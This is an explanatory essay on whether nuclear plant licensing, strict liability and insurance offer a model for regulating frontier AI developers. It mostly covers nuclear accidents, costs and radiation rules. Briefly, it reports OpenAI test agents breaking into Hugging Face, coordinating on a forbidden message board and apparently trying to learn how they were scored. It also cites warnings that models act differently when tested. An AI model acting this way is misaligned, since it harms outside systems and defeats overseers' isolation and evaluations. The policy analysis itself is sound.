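# Nuclear power plant regulation and operator liability as a model for regulating advanced AI

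## What is the nuclear safety regime, and who wants to copy it for AI?

A serious accident at a nuclear power plant can spread radioactive material over a wide area, so countries with nuclear plants place the companies that run them under unusually strict laws. A company needs a licence before it can start running a plant, a public regulator can order it to stop, and it must pay for an accident even if nobody was careless. Since 2023, executives, researchers and former employees of AI companies have proposed that the builders of the most capable AI systems work in a similar way. Some want the licences, some want the liability law, and some are mostly interested in how nuclear plant staff work.

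### Reactors and the companies around them

Inside a reactor, neutrons strike uranium atoms and split them. Each split gives off heat and more neutrons, which split other atoms. Plant staff control this chain reaction with rods that absorb neutrons. Pushing the rods in slows the reaction, and pushing them all the way in stops it. The heat makes steam, which drives a generator.

Water carries heat away from the fuel. It must keep doing so after the chain reaction stops, because radioactive products in the fuel still give off heat. If cooling fails for long enough, the fuel melts, which is called a meltdown. Molten fuel can damage the barriers around it and let radioactive material out. Fuel melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 and at Fukushima in Japan in 2011, though the amount of radiation released differed enormously.

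Engineers try to prevent this with several independent layers of protection. Metal tubes enclose the fuel, a thick steel vessel encloses the tubes, and in most designs a concrete building encloses the vessel. Spare pumps and generators stand by in case the main ones fail. Engineers call this approach defence in depth, and its purpose is to keep any single failure, such as a faulty valve or a tired employee's mistake, from causing a disaster.

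The operator is the company that holds the licence to run the plant and is legally responsible for it. Suppliers design and build the reactor and sell parts and fuel. A regulator, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in the United States, sets safety requirements and sends inspectors. Insurers collect premiums from the operator and pay claims up to a fixed amount. The state writes the laws that govern all of them. In some countries it also owns the operator, and it often promises to pay losses above what private insurance covers, which is called a government backstop.

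### Developers, deployers and model weights

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) uses a definition of frontier AI from earlier work: highly capable foundation models (large models that people can adapt to many tasks) whose abilities could pose a severe risk to public safety.

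Training produces model weights, a file of numbers that makes up the finished model. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough computers can run the model. The developer may keep the weights on its own computers and sell access, or publish them for anyone to download. A deployer is a company or person that uses the model in a product or task, such as a hospital that uses it to sort patients' messages.

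In nuclear power, one company usually designs the reactor and another runs it. A frontier developer that sells access to its model does both jobs, so it resembles both supplier and operator. If it publishes the weights, it is closer to a supplier with thousands of customers it has never met, each running their own copy. Hatz, drawing on work by Sastry and colleagues on the control of computing hardware, notes that releasing trained weights also creates a risk of spread that has no direct nuclear parallel. Someone who steals weights needs only computers to use them, while a stolen reactor design is of little use without uranium and a construction site.

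### Rules before an accident, liability after it

A state can regulate a dangerous business before any harm occurs by requiring a licence, sending inspectors and forbidding certain practices. After harm occurs, it can make the responsible company compensate the victims. A company that expects to pay for an accident also has a reason to prevent one.

That reason is stronger under some kinds of liability than others. Under fault-based liability, victims must show that the company failed to take reasonable care, whereas under strict liability they need to show only that its activity caused their loss.

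Suppose a precaution costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a $1 billion accident from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. It saves $5 million in expected losses, so it is worth buying. Under a fault rule, the company pays for an accident only if a court finds that it should have taken the precaution, and in a new and technical field the court may never learn that the precaution existed. The company pays in either case under strict liability, so it has a reason to look for such precautions itself.

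Now suppose that the company owns only $100 million. It cannot lose more than that, so the precaution saves it just $500,000, and a company that considers only its own finances will not spend $2 million on it. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when its assets are too small to pay for the harm it could cause. This is one reason why nuclear law also requires licences and inspections, which apply before anyone is hurt, and insurance, which provides money for compensation the operator owes.

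Five parts of the nuclear regime bear on AI:

- Permission to operate. A company must obtain a licence before it runs a reactor, and it is for the company to show that the plant is safe. A documented argument of this kind, backed by evidence and tied to a particular use, is a safety case.
- Shutdown orders. The regulator can order a working plant to stop, even if no accident has happened.
- Operator liability. The operator owes compensation for an accident whether or not it was at fault. In most nuclear countries the law also directs all claims to the operator and away from its suppliers, which lawyers call channelling, and many countries set a maximum, or liability cap, on what the operator must pay for one accident.
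- Compulsory insurance. The operator must hold cover or some other proof that it can pay. In the United States the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as Congress later amended it, adds a retrospective premium, a sum that every reactor operator owes after an accident at any plant has exceeded the first layer of cover.
- The division of roles between the state and private owners. Governments own the plants in some countries and license private companies in others, and in both cases they tend to carry part of the largest losses.

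### Who has asked for what

The best-known early request came from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. At a United States Senate hearing in May 2023, he asked for a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could withdraw the licence from a company that broke safety standards. From the list above, Altman wanted permission to operate and a power close to a shutdown order. The same month, he and two OpenAI colleagues, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published *Governance of superintelligence*. It proposed an international body for the most advanced systems, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. Neither proposal dealt with who should pay for an accident. Altman later moved away from licensing, and told another Senate hearing in May 2025 that requiring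 government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

Hatz, of Uppsala University's Department of Peace and Conflict Research, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that a fairly new group of them deals with safety rules within a single country. Judge and colleagues, Manheim and colleagues, and Ortega are among those who want a single outside body with a clear mandate to audit developers or respond to incidents. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues want developers to show in advance that their work keeps certain risks below a set threshold. They call this principle affirmative safety, and Hatz describes it as a cornerstone of modern nuclear regulation. Cristian Trout treats the nuclear liability system, which combines channelling, caps, compulsory insurance and government indemnity, as a precedent for handling catastrophic AI accidents.

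The idea of public ownership goes back further, to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946. Written for the American government, it proposed giving an international authority a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the version of the plan that reached the United Nations. Hatz reports that Emery-Xu and colleagues have revived the idea for emerging technologies, and they admit that it would require states to give up a good deal of sovereignty and has no modern precedent.

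For three years this was mostly a discussion among specialists, until an accident during testing brought it to a wider public. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the cybersecurity skills of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR (August 2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. As far as METR could tell, they were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

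The case only loosely resembles a reactor accident, since no one died and nothing irreversible escaped. It still matters for any scheme based on nuclear regulation, for two reasons. The barriers meant to contain the agents failed, which defence in depth exists to prevent. The harm also came before OpenAI had released a product, so a licence that covered only the sale of finished models would have come too late. A reactor licence covers the reactor's operation from the start.

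California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). A claimant has to prove this kind of carelessness under a fault rule, but not under strict liability.

### Robinson and Bhardwaj

The call for nuclear-level safeguards that newspapers reported most widely came from David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He resigned and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, in an essay titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had spent three and a half years at the company. He had helped draft its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how OpenAI handles severe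 risks, and had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). These documents were much of the evidence that OpenAI offered the public for the safety of its products.

Robinson's argument starts from what OpenAI calls iterative deployment: releasing a system, watching for problems, then improving the safeguards. He grants that the company has done well with this method. But it depends on learning from failures, and he thinks those failures grow as systems become more capable, citing the Hugging Face break-in as one example. According to TechCrunch passages relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wants frontier developers to work the way a large airport or a nuclear plant does, with several backups for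 each safeguard and "careful, time-consuming planning", because people will sometimes make mistakes and none of those mistakes should lead to a disaster. He adds that he never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*, quotes his shorter version: "AI companies don't know how – but other people do".

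In the essay, Robinson also describes the industry's measures of how well AI systems match human values as coarse. A nuclear-style regulator would need such measures. According to the French news agency AFP's account, published in Japan Today as *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, he also warns that models are getting better at noticing when someone is testing them and may behave differently in real use. An inspector of pumps and valves does not face this problem. If Robinson is right, a developer could run its organisation as carefully as a nuclear plant and still lack good evidence for a safety case.

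Some coverage made the proposal sound more focused on law than it was. The headline of Chen (2026) is *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. As Bot Mutiny relays the essay, however, Robinson wants the debate to go beyond "specific rules or new laws" to the culture inside the companies, and his complaint is about staffing, haste and habits. He doubts that he could have changed OpenAI by staying, because he and his colleagues were too busy to consider large changes, and he concludes that stronger incentives for safety have to come from outside the companies. He leaves open what these incentives should be, but licences, strict liability or insurance premiums could provide them.

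OpenAI answered that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Constantin gives some support for this, reporting that in the same week OpenAI shelved the launch of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed the company's own safety tests. However, OpenAI alone made that decision, whereas a nuclear operator may choose to stop its reactor but can be overruled by the regulator if it chooses to keep running.

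The US government was not applying outside pressure at the time. AFP reports that AI executives committed at a White House meeting that week to regulate themselves through internal controls and outside analysts, and that President Trump opposed government rules. Bot Mutiny, again drawing on TechCrunch, describes the pledge as non-binding.

*AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an opinion article by Akhil Bhardwaj published on the science news site Live Science on 24 October 2026, presents the nuclear industry, which learned to police itself, as a model for AI companies. Bhardwaj describes the largest AI companies as hostages of one another. If one pushes ahead recklessly, the others may feel that they have to follow, and if one releases a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, the others may take it as permission. Bhardwaj mentions a case in Australia in which an AI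 system hacked a government healthcare website, and fears that a later incident could shut down an electricity grid or a city's water supply. Bhardwaj considers government regulation essential, but sees a more immediate question in whether the companies can act by themselves before they lose credibility and face legal consequences.

The word "hostages" reflects the idea that an accident at one company can ruin the business of all. Nuclear power offers some evidence for this. According to an essay quoted by Gruber (2026) on the blog Daring Fireball, American utilities cancelled more than a hundred planned reactors after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and the industry had built up no public trust before the accidents. Alvin Weinberg, a reactor pioneer, had admitted in 1976 that the industry's leaders had misjudged public acceptance "rather badly". The accidents were not the only cause of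 the cancellations, since utilities had begun to cancel orders before 1979 as costs rose and demand for electricity slowed. Still, the accidents also hurt reactor owners who had never had one. Bhardwaj is counting on AI companies to foresee this risk and check on each other before an accident happens.

### Does the comparison mislead?

Most comparisons between AI and nuclear technology have been about bombs. In 2023 Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*. Altman has since likened building superhuman AI to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that made the first atomic bombs. Much of the literature that Hatz reviewed also starts from nuclear weapons, and deals with arms races,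 deterrence, treaties and the IAEA.

Critics reply that AI and nuclear technology differ too much for the comparison to be useful. Hatz collects their reasons. A nuclear weapon is a narrow military device, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. Software is also hard to detect, private companies lead AI development, experts disagree about how dangerous AI is, and the technology changes quickly and unpredictably.

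Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, object more broadly to policies that borrow from nuclear non-proliferation, including licences for building powerful AI models. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that such policies are hard to enforce once the knowledge has spread, and that they concentrate the technology in a few hands, where one failure does more damage. They expect AI to spread through society over decades, much as electricity did, which would leave people time to notice failures and correct them. They would rather make society better at absorbing failures.

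Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful without supplying a template. Nuclear history has given writers on AI a vocabulary for strategic problems, a set of failures to avoid, and examples of bold proposals that serious people once considered. They can also learn from finding that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but it does not support writing any particular nuclear rule into AI law.

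Civil nuclear power is a much closer comparison for frontier AI developers than a missile force is. A nuclear power plant is useful but can cause serious accidents, a company runs it for profit, and the state aims to let it run safely. Hatz finds writers on domestic safety rules "quite optimistic" that AI regulation can build on proven frameworks from nuclear power, aviation and other risky industries. Some of that optimism may come from how she selected the works, because she included only those that set out to draw insights from the nuclear case. Regulators can also start from other models, as the European Union did with its AI Act, which owes more to product safety law.

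Some objections to comparing AI with nuclear weapons do not apply to the comparison with power plants. Private control is no longer a difference, since private companies own many reactors. Detection is easier while a developer is training a model in a large data centre, but becomes hard again once copies of the weights are in circulation. The generality of AI remains a real problem for the comparison. A reactor has one purpose and one main way of causing a catastrophe, the release of radioactive material, so a regulator knows what to ask about. A general-purpose model can do harm through any of its capabilities, and its developer may not know them all.

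The reply also doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor, whose objection extends to licences themselves. They disagree with Robinson about how AI fails. If failures stay small enough for people to learn from each one, trial and error is a sensible way to make AI safer, and licensing would mostly slow that process and protect the companies that already hold licences. If a single failure could be at least as large as a meltdown, somebody has to check the system before it runs. The Hugging Face break-in does not settle the disagreement, because it was bigger than any earlier incident of its kind, but OpenAI, Hugging Face and the public could all still learn from it.

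## What has nuclear regulation achieved, and what has it cost?

Nuclear power kills far fewer people per unit of electricity than coal or gas, and its regulators deserve some of the credit. American nuclear plants also became so expensive that utilities almost stopped ordering them, and coal and gas plants filled much of the gap. Whether the rules are worth copying for AI depends on how much they contributed to each of these results.

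### Three accidents

On 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island stopped. The reactor shut itself down within seconds, but a valve that had opened to relieve pressure stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators thought the system had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. As a result, about half the core melted, though the containment building held.

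Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there made the same mistake, but the fuel was not damaged. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) knew about the incident and did not warn other plants. In a November 2025 report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, the safety engineers Guerra and Khlaaf add that a 1975 government study had ranked this type of accident among the most probable. The NRC had backed away from that study shortly before the accident.

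Chernobyl's reactor was a Soviet design that could gain power as its cooling water turned to steam. On 26 April 1986 its operators were running an electrical test at very low power, with several safety systems switched off and most control rods out. When they pushed the rods back in, the rods' graphite tips briefly sped up the chain reaction. The reactor, which had no full containment building, exploded and burned for days. Engineers had noticed the effect of the rod tips at another plant in 1983, but the designers did not fix it, and the Soviet inspectorate had too little authority over the ministries that built and ran the plants to force a fix.

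On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the grid. The reactors shut down and the diesel generators started. Less than an hour later a tsunami about 14 metres high struck the site, which its owner, TEPCO, had prepared for waves of less than 6 metres. The water disabled most of the generators and switchgear, the pumps lost power, and three cores melted. TEPCO had calculated in 2008 that a wave could exceed 15 metres, but it gave the regulator that figure only four days before the accident. Under official Japanese guidelines, operators also did not need to plan for a long loss of power.

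### Why the death tolls differ so much

Two workers died from the explosion at Chernobyl, and 28 workers and firefighters died of radiation sickness within months. By 2005 doctors had found about 6,000 cases of thyroid cancer among people exposed as children, and 15 of those patients had died. Any further cancers and deaths can only be estimated, because nobody can tell a cancer caused by radiation from any other cancer.

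Most of these calculations use the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any dose of radiation, however small, raises the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. Radiation specialists in the United States measure dose in rem, a unit that accounts for how harmful each kind of radiation is. The average American receives about 0.3 rem a year from natural sources. A common estimate is one extra cancer death for every 2,000 person-rem, whether 2,000 people each receive 1 rem or 2 million people each receive a thousandth of a rem. About 2 million people near Three Mile Island each received roughly a thousandth of a rem, so the model predicts one extra cancer death there.

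Estimates of Chernobyl's death toll depend on how many lightly exposed people they include. In 2006, the World Health Organization (WHO) projected up to 4,000 deaths among the 600,000 most exposed people, and about 9,000 when it included the wider population of the contaminated regions. That same year, Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues estimated 16,000 deaths across Europe by 2065, with a range of 6,700 to 38,000. Ian Fairlie and David Sumner included the rest of the world and estimated 30,000 to 60,000 deaths. They multiplied a collective dose of 60 million person-rem by the usual risk per unit of dose to get the lower figure, and by twice that risk to get the higher one. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation declines to give a total because it considers the risk model too uncertain at such low doses.

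Fukushima's radiation killed no one at the time. The Japanese government has attributed one later death to radiation, that of a worker with lung cancer, and the UN committee expects no detectable rise in cancer among the public. John Ten Hoeve and Mark Jacobson used the linear model to project 130 deaths, with a range from 15 to 1,100. The evacuation did far more harm. Officials in Fukushima prefecture have linked about 2,300 deaths to the disaster's aftermath, many among old people who had to leave hospitals and care homes. Some of those deaths resulted from the earthquake and tsunami rather than the reactor accident.

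### Deaths per unit of electricity

Hannah Ritchie of the research site Our World in Data made the best-known comparison, in *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* (2020, since updated). For coal and gas, Ritchie used estimates that Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson published in The Lancet in 2007. These include deaths from accidents and from air pollution, the latter based on models of how pollution from European power stations reaches people and on known rates of illness and death. For nuclear power, Ritchie assumed 433 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,314 from Fukushima, and divided them by the world's nuclear electricity production from 1965 to 2021, about 96,900 terawatt-hours. One terawatt-hour is roughly what 150,000 Europeans use in a year.

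The last two rows of the table repeat Ritchie's division with higher tolls for Chernobyl.

| Source of electricity | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Gas | 2.8 |
| Nuclear, Ritchie's count | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, with 9,000 deaths from Chernobyl | 0.12 |
| Nuclear, with 60,000 deaths from Chernobyl | 0.64 |

Even with the highest of these death tolls, nuclear power has a much lower death rate than gas. The coal and gas figures are dated, and they would be lower for a modern plant with good filters and higher for an old plant in a crowded region. They also leave out the effects of climate change, while the nuclear figures leave out deaths among uranium miners. The gap between nuclear power and coal is so large that these problems probably don't close it.

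### How much of the record belongs to regulators?

Guerra and Khlaaf attribute the industry's record to its safety practices and regulations, and reject the idea that fission is simply a low-risk way to make electricity. Keeping reactors safe does take effort, but their design also helps. In the water-cooled reactors that most countries use, the water also slows the neutrons enough to keep the chain reaction going, so the reaction dies away if the water boils off. The industry settled on this type largely because the US Navy had already developed it for submarines. Regulators deserve more credit for the containment building, which American licensing practice came to require.

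Operators have also learned from one another. In *A Nuclear Fission Regulatory Blank Slate* (2025), the blogger Austin Vernon notes that the NRC leaves standards for operator training to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American plant owners founded after Three Mile Island. The institute's standards are often stricter than the government's. Vernon argues that owners accept this because dealing with the NRC is so expensive that they want to avoid its attention. If he is right, the NRC also deserves some credit for the industry's self-discipline.

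It is hard to be more exact because the world has never had more than about 450 reactors running at once, and three accidents are too few to show which rules have prevented others. The two worst, Chernobyl and Fukushima, happened under regulators who could not or did not overrule the plant's owner, which fits the view that strong regulators save lives. But Chernobyl also involved an unusually dangerous reactor design, Fukushima involved a tsunami, and the third accident, Three Mile Island, happened under the NRC. Predicted rates of core damage do not settle the matter either, since they depend on the same limited experience.

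### Why American plants became so expensive

*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) collected overnight construction costs, which exclude interest, for 107 American plants. Costs in most industries fall as companies gain experience, but those of American reactors more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. In three of the four standard designs the paper examined, the first plant was the cheapest. The most recent American project, two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, was first estimated at $14 billion and cost about $35 billion.

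People who blame regulation can point out that costs rose fastest in the 1970s and 1980s, when rules were multiplying. Eash-Gates and colleagues studied one widely used reactor design, which stayed the same from 1976 to 1987, and found that indirect costs such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings accounted for 72 per cent of its cost increase over that period. An Energy Department database listed reasons for this in 1988: safety rules and standards had proliferated, builders had to redo work as requirements changed, managers were preoccupied with inspections, and morale on site was low.

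To separate the causes, the researchers modelled one part of the plant in detail, the containment building. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30 per cent of the rise to safety staff and inspections interfering with work on site, and about another 30 per cent to research and development, mainly the switch to a new design with a much thicker steel shell. They attributed most of the rest to construction crews becoming less productive. According to one set of interviews, workers were unproductive for 75 per cent of their scheduled hours, often because they were waiting for tools, materials or another crew.

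The 30 per cent figure covers only the direct costs of one building, which made up 3 to 4 per cent of a plant's total in the 1970s and 1980s, so it is not regulation's share of the whole overrun, as some people assume. It may be too low even for that building. The thicker shell was part of a cooling system that needs less human help in an emergency, so the research category includes some spending on safety. The researchers also accept that rules may have contributed indirectly to the crews' poor performance. Regulation was probably a large cause of the increase, but not the only one.

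In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus reported that costs rose much more slowly in many other countries with regulators than in the United States, and fell in South Korea. Eash-Gates and colleagues caution that outsiders have verified few of the Asian figures. They also cite work on France and the United States in which repeating a standard design lowered costs and changing the design raised them. Jessika Trancik, the senior researcher on the Eash-Gates study, said in MIT News' *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S.* that engineers should design plants that can adapt to rule changes or surprises at the site without a late redesign.

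### What happens without the reactors

If high costs or public fear keep reactors from running, other sources have to supply the electricity. Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors soon after Fukushima. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha, 2019) used hourly data from power stations to train a statistical model, which estimated how each station would have run if the reactors had stayed open. It found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost power, and estimated that the extra pollution caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year. At that rate, the closures would have taken less than four years to cause as many deaths as the 4,000 the WHO projected from Chernobyl. Both figures are statistical estimates that depend on assumptions about the harm from small exposures.

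In Japan the harm came partly through higher electricity prices. After 2011 the country shut down all its reactors, and the imported fuel that replaced them raised prices by as much as 38 per cent in some regions. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, by Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi (2019), compared regions with larger and smaller increases. Where prices rose more, people used less electricity and more of them died in cold weather. The paper estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 cities with 28 per cent of Japan's population. Pushker Kharecha and Makiko Sato (2019) calculated that Germany and Japan could together have prevented about 28,000 deaths from air pollution by 2017 if they had cut coal instead of nuclear power.

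These studies are strong evidence that closing a working reactor can cause deaths. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of licensing rules, because Germany's government chose to close plants that its regulators had allowed to run, and Japan was responding to a real disaster with a new regulator and stricter standards. Estimating the harm from not building plants requires imagining a different history. Peter Lang (2017) assumed that the falling costs and rapid construction of the 1960s had continued, and concluded that nuclear power could have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths over three decades. Whether costs would have kept falling for that long is the point in dispute.

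### The dispute over small doses

Critics of nuclear regulation often focus on a rule called ALARA, short for "as low as reasonably achievable". American law limits doses to 5 rem a year for workers and 0.1 rem a year for the public. The public limit is equivalent to about ten chest X-rays, according to figures in ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026). ALARA also requires operators to keep trying to reduce doses below the legal limits, as far as is reasonable (Pappas, *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, 2026). The rule follows from the linear model, in which every reduction in dose prevents some harm.

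It is hard to test whether very small doses of radiation cause harm. If 100,000 people each receive 1 rem, the linear model predicts 50 extra cancer deaths. But about 20 per cent of Americans die of solid cancers anyway, or about 20,000 people in a group this size, and chance alone could easily change that number by more than 100. The NRC describes this as a problem of signal and noise. Cells can repair damaged DNA, so the true risk at low doses may be smaller than the linear model predicts.

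Jack Devanney, founder of the reactor company Thorcon, wants to replace the linear model with an S-shaped curve, in which small doses do much less harm. Vernon summarises Devanney's proposals without vouching for the biology, and explains that this change would give engineers more freedom in design. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) quotes a narrower complaint from the American Nuclear Society, a professional body. The society says that ALARA should balance the cost of lowering a dose against the benefit, but that in practice it often becomes an effort to minimise the dose whatever the cost.

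Guerra and Khlaaf agree that ALARA is meant to balance costs and benefits, and they think critics mistake it for a demand for the lowest possible dose. They say that any operators or inspectors who apply it badly should change their practice, and that the standard should stay. They defend the linear model as the consensus of the main international bodies, which have considered the rival models and found too little human data at low doses to support them. They also warn that the same model is used to estimate how many people a large accident would harm, so if regulators assumed less harm, designers could justify weaker barriers.

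The NRC once took much the same position. In 2021 it rejected three petitions against the linear model and said that ALARA required only reasonable measures. It now says that ALARA has lacked a clear stopping point, and that plant owners commonly spend more to avoid a given dose than its benchmark of $5,200 per person-rem. That works out to about $10 million for each death the linear model predicts, which is in the range American agencies use for other risks. A $100,000 shield that spares the workforce 10 person-rem would fail this test, because the benchmark values that reduction at $52,000.

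### The 2025 order and what followed

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on reform of the NRC. It set a goal of raising American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050 and gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor. It also required the NRC to reconsider both ALARA and the linear model, which according to the order "lack sound scientific basis". Another criticism in the order was that plants had to protect against radiation below natural levels. This is correct, since the dose limit for the public is about a third of the natural dose, but it does not show that the added dose is harmless.

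The NRC's answer, published on 1 July 2026, gave each side something. The agency kept the linear model because it found no accepted alternative, and it declined to set a dose below which there is no cancer risk. According to one analysis it cites, such a threshold, if it exists, is no higher than 1 rem. But the NRC proposed to replace ALARA in its rules with a "graded approach", in which fixed duties apply at fixed doses. For example, according to Zhang, an operator must train workers who may receive more than 0.1 rem a year and monitor those who may receive more than 0.5 rem. The main dose limits would stay, although the NRC could allow exceptions. The NRC also proposed higher limits for radioactive releases, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026).

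The NRC expects the change to save the industry about $9.5 million a year. If all of that went to the roughly 94 reactors operating in the United States, each would save about $100,000 a year, while a plant costs billions to build. Such a small saving weighs against the claim that ALARA is responsible for the price of nuclear power. However, the NRC did not quantify every benefit, and its chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that he expects the change to make more of a difference for companies designing new, smaller reactors than for existing plants. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that has long criticised the industry's safety, warned that parts of the proposal could raise people's radiation doses, ABC News reports.

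The NRC's proposal to drop ALARA was not yet final in late August (Brumfiel, 2026, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule*). The Energy Department, which authorises some test reactors itself, had already dropped ALARA without asking for public comment. The NRC had also proposed a broad rewrite of its licensing and oversight rules, which it called the most significant change in years (Nuclear News, 2026, *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*).

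The rules the NRC completed that autumn dealt mostly with procedure. In October it finished its first major change to reactor regulation under the order. The change lets applicants use test results from reactors built for the Energy Department or the military (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026), but they must still show that their own plant meets the NRC's requirements. A week later the NRC shortened disputed licensing hearings, aiming to settle most within about a year. In November it told its independent committee of reactor experts to concentrate on new designs and important safety questions (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). It is too early to know whether these changes will make reactors cheaper or less safe.

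AI is one reason for the hurry, because data centres need electricity. The NRC lists global competition in AI among the factors that call for urgent action. Guerra and Khlaaf object that the public would bear more radiation risk so that AI companies can have more electricity, and would not get the benefits that used to justify the risk. They also argue that the White House has weakened the NRC's independence by putting its rules under the president's budget office, and that deadlines are dangerous when a reactor design has no safety record. They compare the loosening of standards to the complacency that preceded the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

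### What each side infers for AI

People who want nuclear-style rules for AI, such as David Robinson, see the nuclear record as evidence that an industry can handle a dangerous technology with few deaths if it checks its systems before they run and plans for human error. The accidents also support their case, because in all three somebody had already seen the warning sign, and a regulator with more information or authority could have acted on it. An AI regulator would need to learn of near misses at every company and be able to make the other companies respond.

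Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, draws the opposite lesson in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He calls the failure to build far more nuclear plants a catastrophic mistake, blames the precautionary principle (the idea that a new technology should be proven safe first), and argues that slowing AI down will cause deaths that AI could have prevented. The evidence from Germany and Japan supports part of this argument. Nuclear regulators don't have to answer for deaths from coal smoke, which appear only in statistics, whereas an accident has identifiable victims and leads to an inquiry. Similarly, an AI regulator would not have to answer for people who died because it delayed a system able to find new medicines.

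The argument is harder to apply to AI than Andreessen suggests. Researchers can estimate what Germany lost because they know what replaced the reactors and roughly how many people coal kills. Nobody has comparable figures for the good a delayed AI model would have done or the chance that it would have caused a disaster. The length of the delay matters too. A reactor cancelled in 1980 would have displaced coal for decades, while holding back a model for three months forgoes only three months of its benefits, unless the rules stop its developer from building it at all.

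In the construction studies, much of the expense came from requirements that changed while plants were half built. An AI regulator could therefore save developers a good deal of money by settling its requirements before a training run starts, though this is difficult when the technology changes every few months. A duty modelled on ALARA, to make AI as safe as reasonably achievable, would also need a stopping point. The NRC could at least propose one in dollars per person-rem, but AI developers have no agreed unit of risk to price.

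## What must an operator prove before it starts, and could an AI developer prove it?

For about fifty years, reactor designers have measured risk by how often, per year of operation, they expect a reactor's core to suffer serious damage. AI developers have no agreed unit of risk. Even with a low estimate of core damage, an operator must describe the accidents that could happen at its plant and show how the plant would withstand each of them before it can get a licence.

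### From the application to the inspector's office

An American company that wants to run a reactor applies to the NRC. Under the older procedure, it needs a permit to build and then a licence to operate. Under the newer one, it can apply for both together and use a design the NRC has already certified. The owners of the Vogtle plant used the newer procedure, applying in 2008 and getting their licence in 2012. An application covers the design, the risk of earthquakes and floods at the site, staff training, security, emergency plans and the company's finances. When NuScale asked the NRC to certify a small reactor in 2016, it sent about 12,000 pages.

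Many of those pages deal with design-basis accidents, a fixed list of accidents that the plant must withstand. One is a sudden break in the largest pipe that carries cooling water. The designer must assume that the plant loses grid power at the same time and that one important piece of safety equipment fails. The calculations must still show that emergency cooling keeps the metal tubes around the fuel below about 1,200°C, because hotter tubes react quickly with steam and turn brittle. The list can fail to protect the plant if the people who write it underestimate a hazard, as they did with the tsunami at Fukushima.

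The applicant must also show what happens when the first protection fails. The International Atomic Energy Agency describes five levels of defence in depth. Careful design and maintenance prevent faults, and control systems correct small ones. Safety systems deal with design-basis accidents, which are those the plant is designed to withstand. If the fuel melts anyway, further equipment and procedures limit the damage, and emergency plans protect people nearby if radiation escapes.

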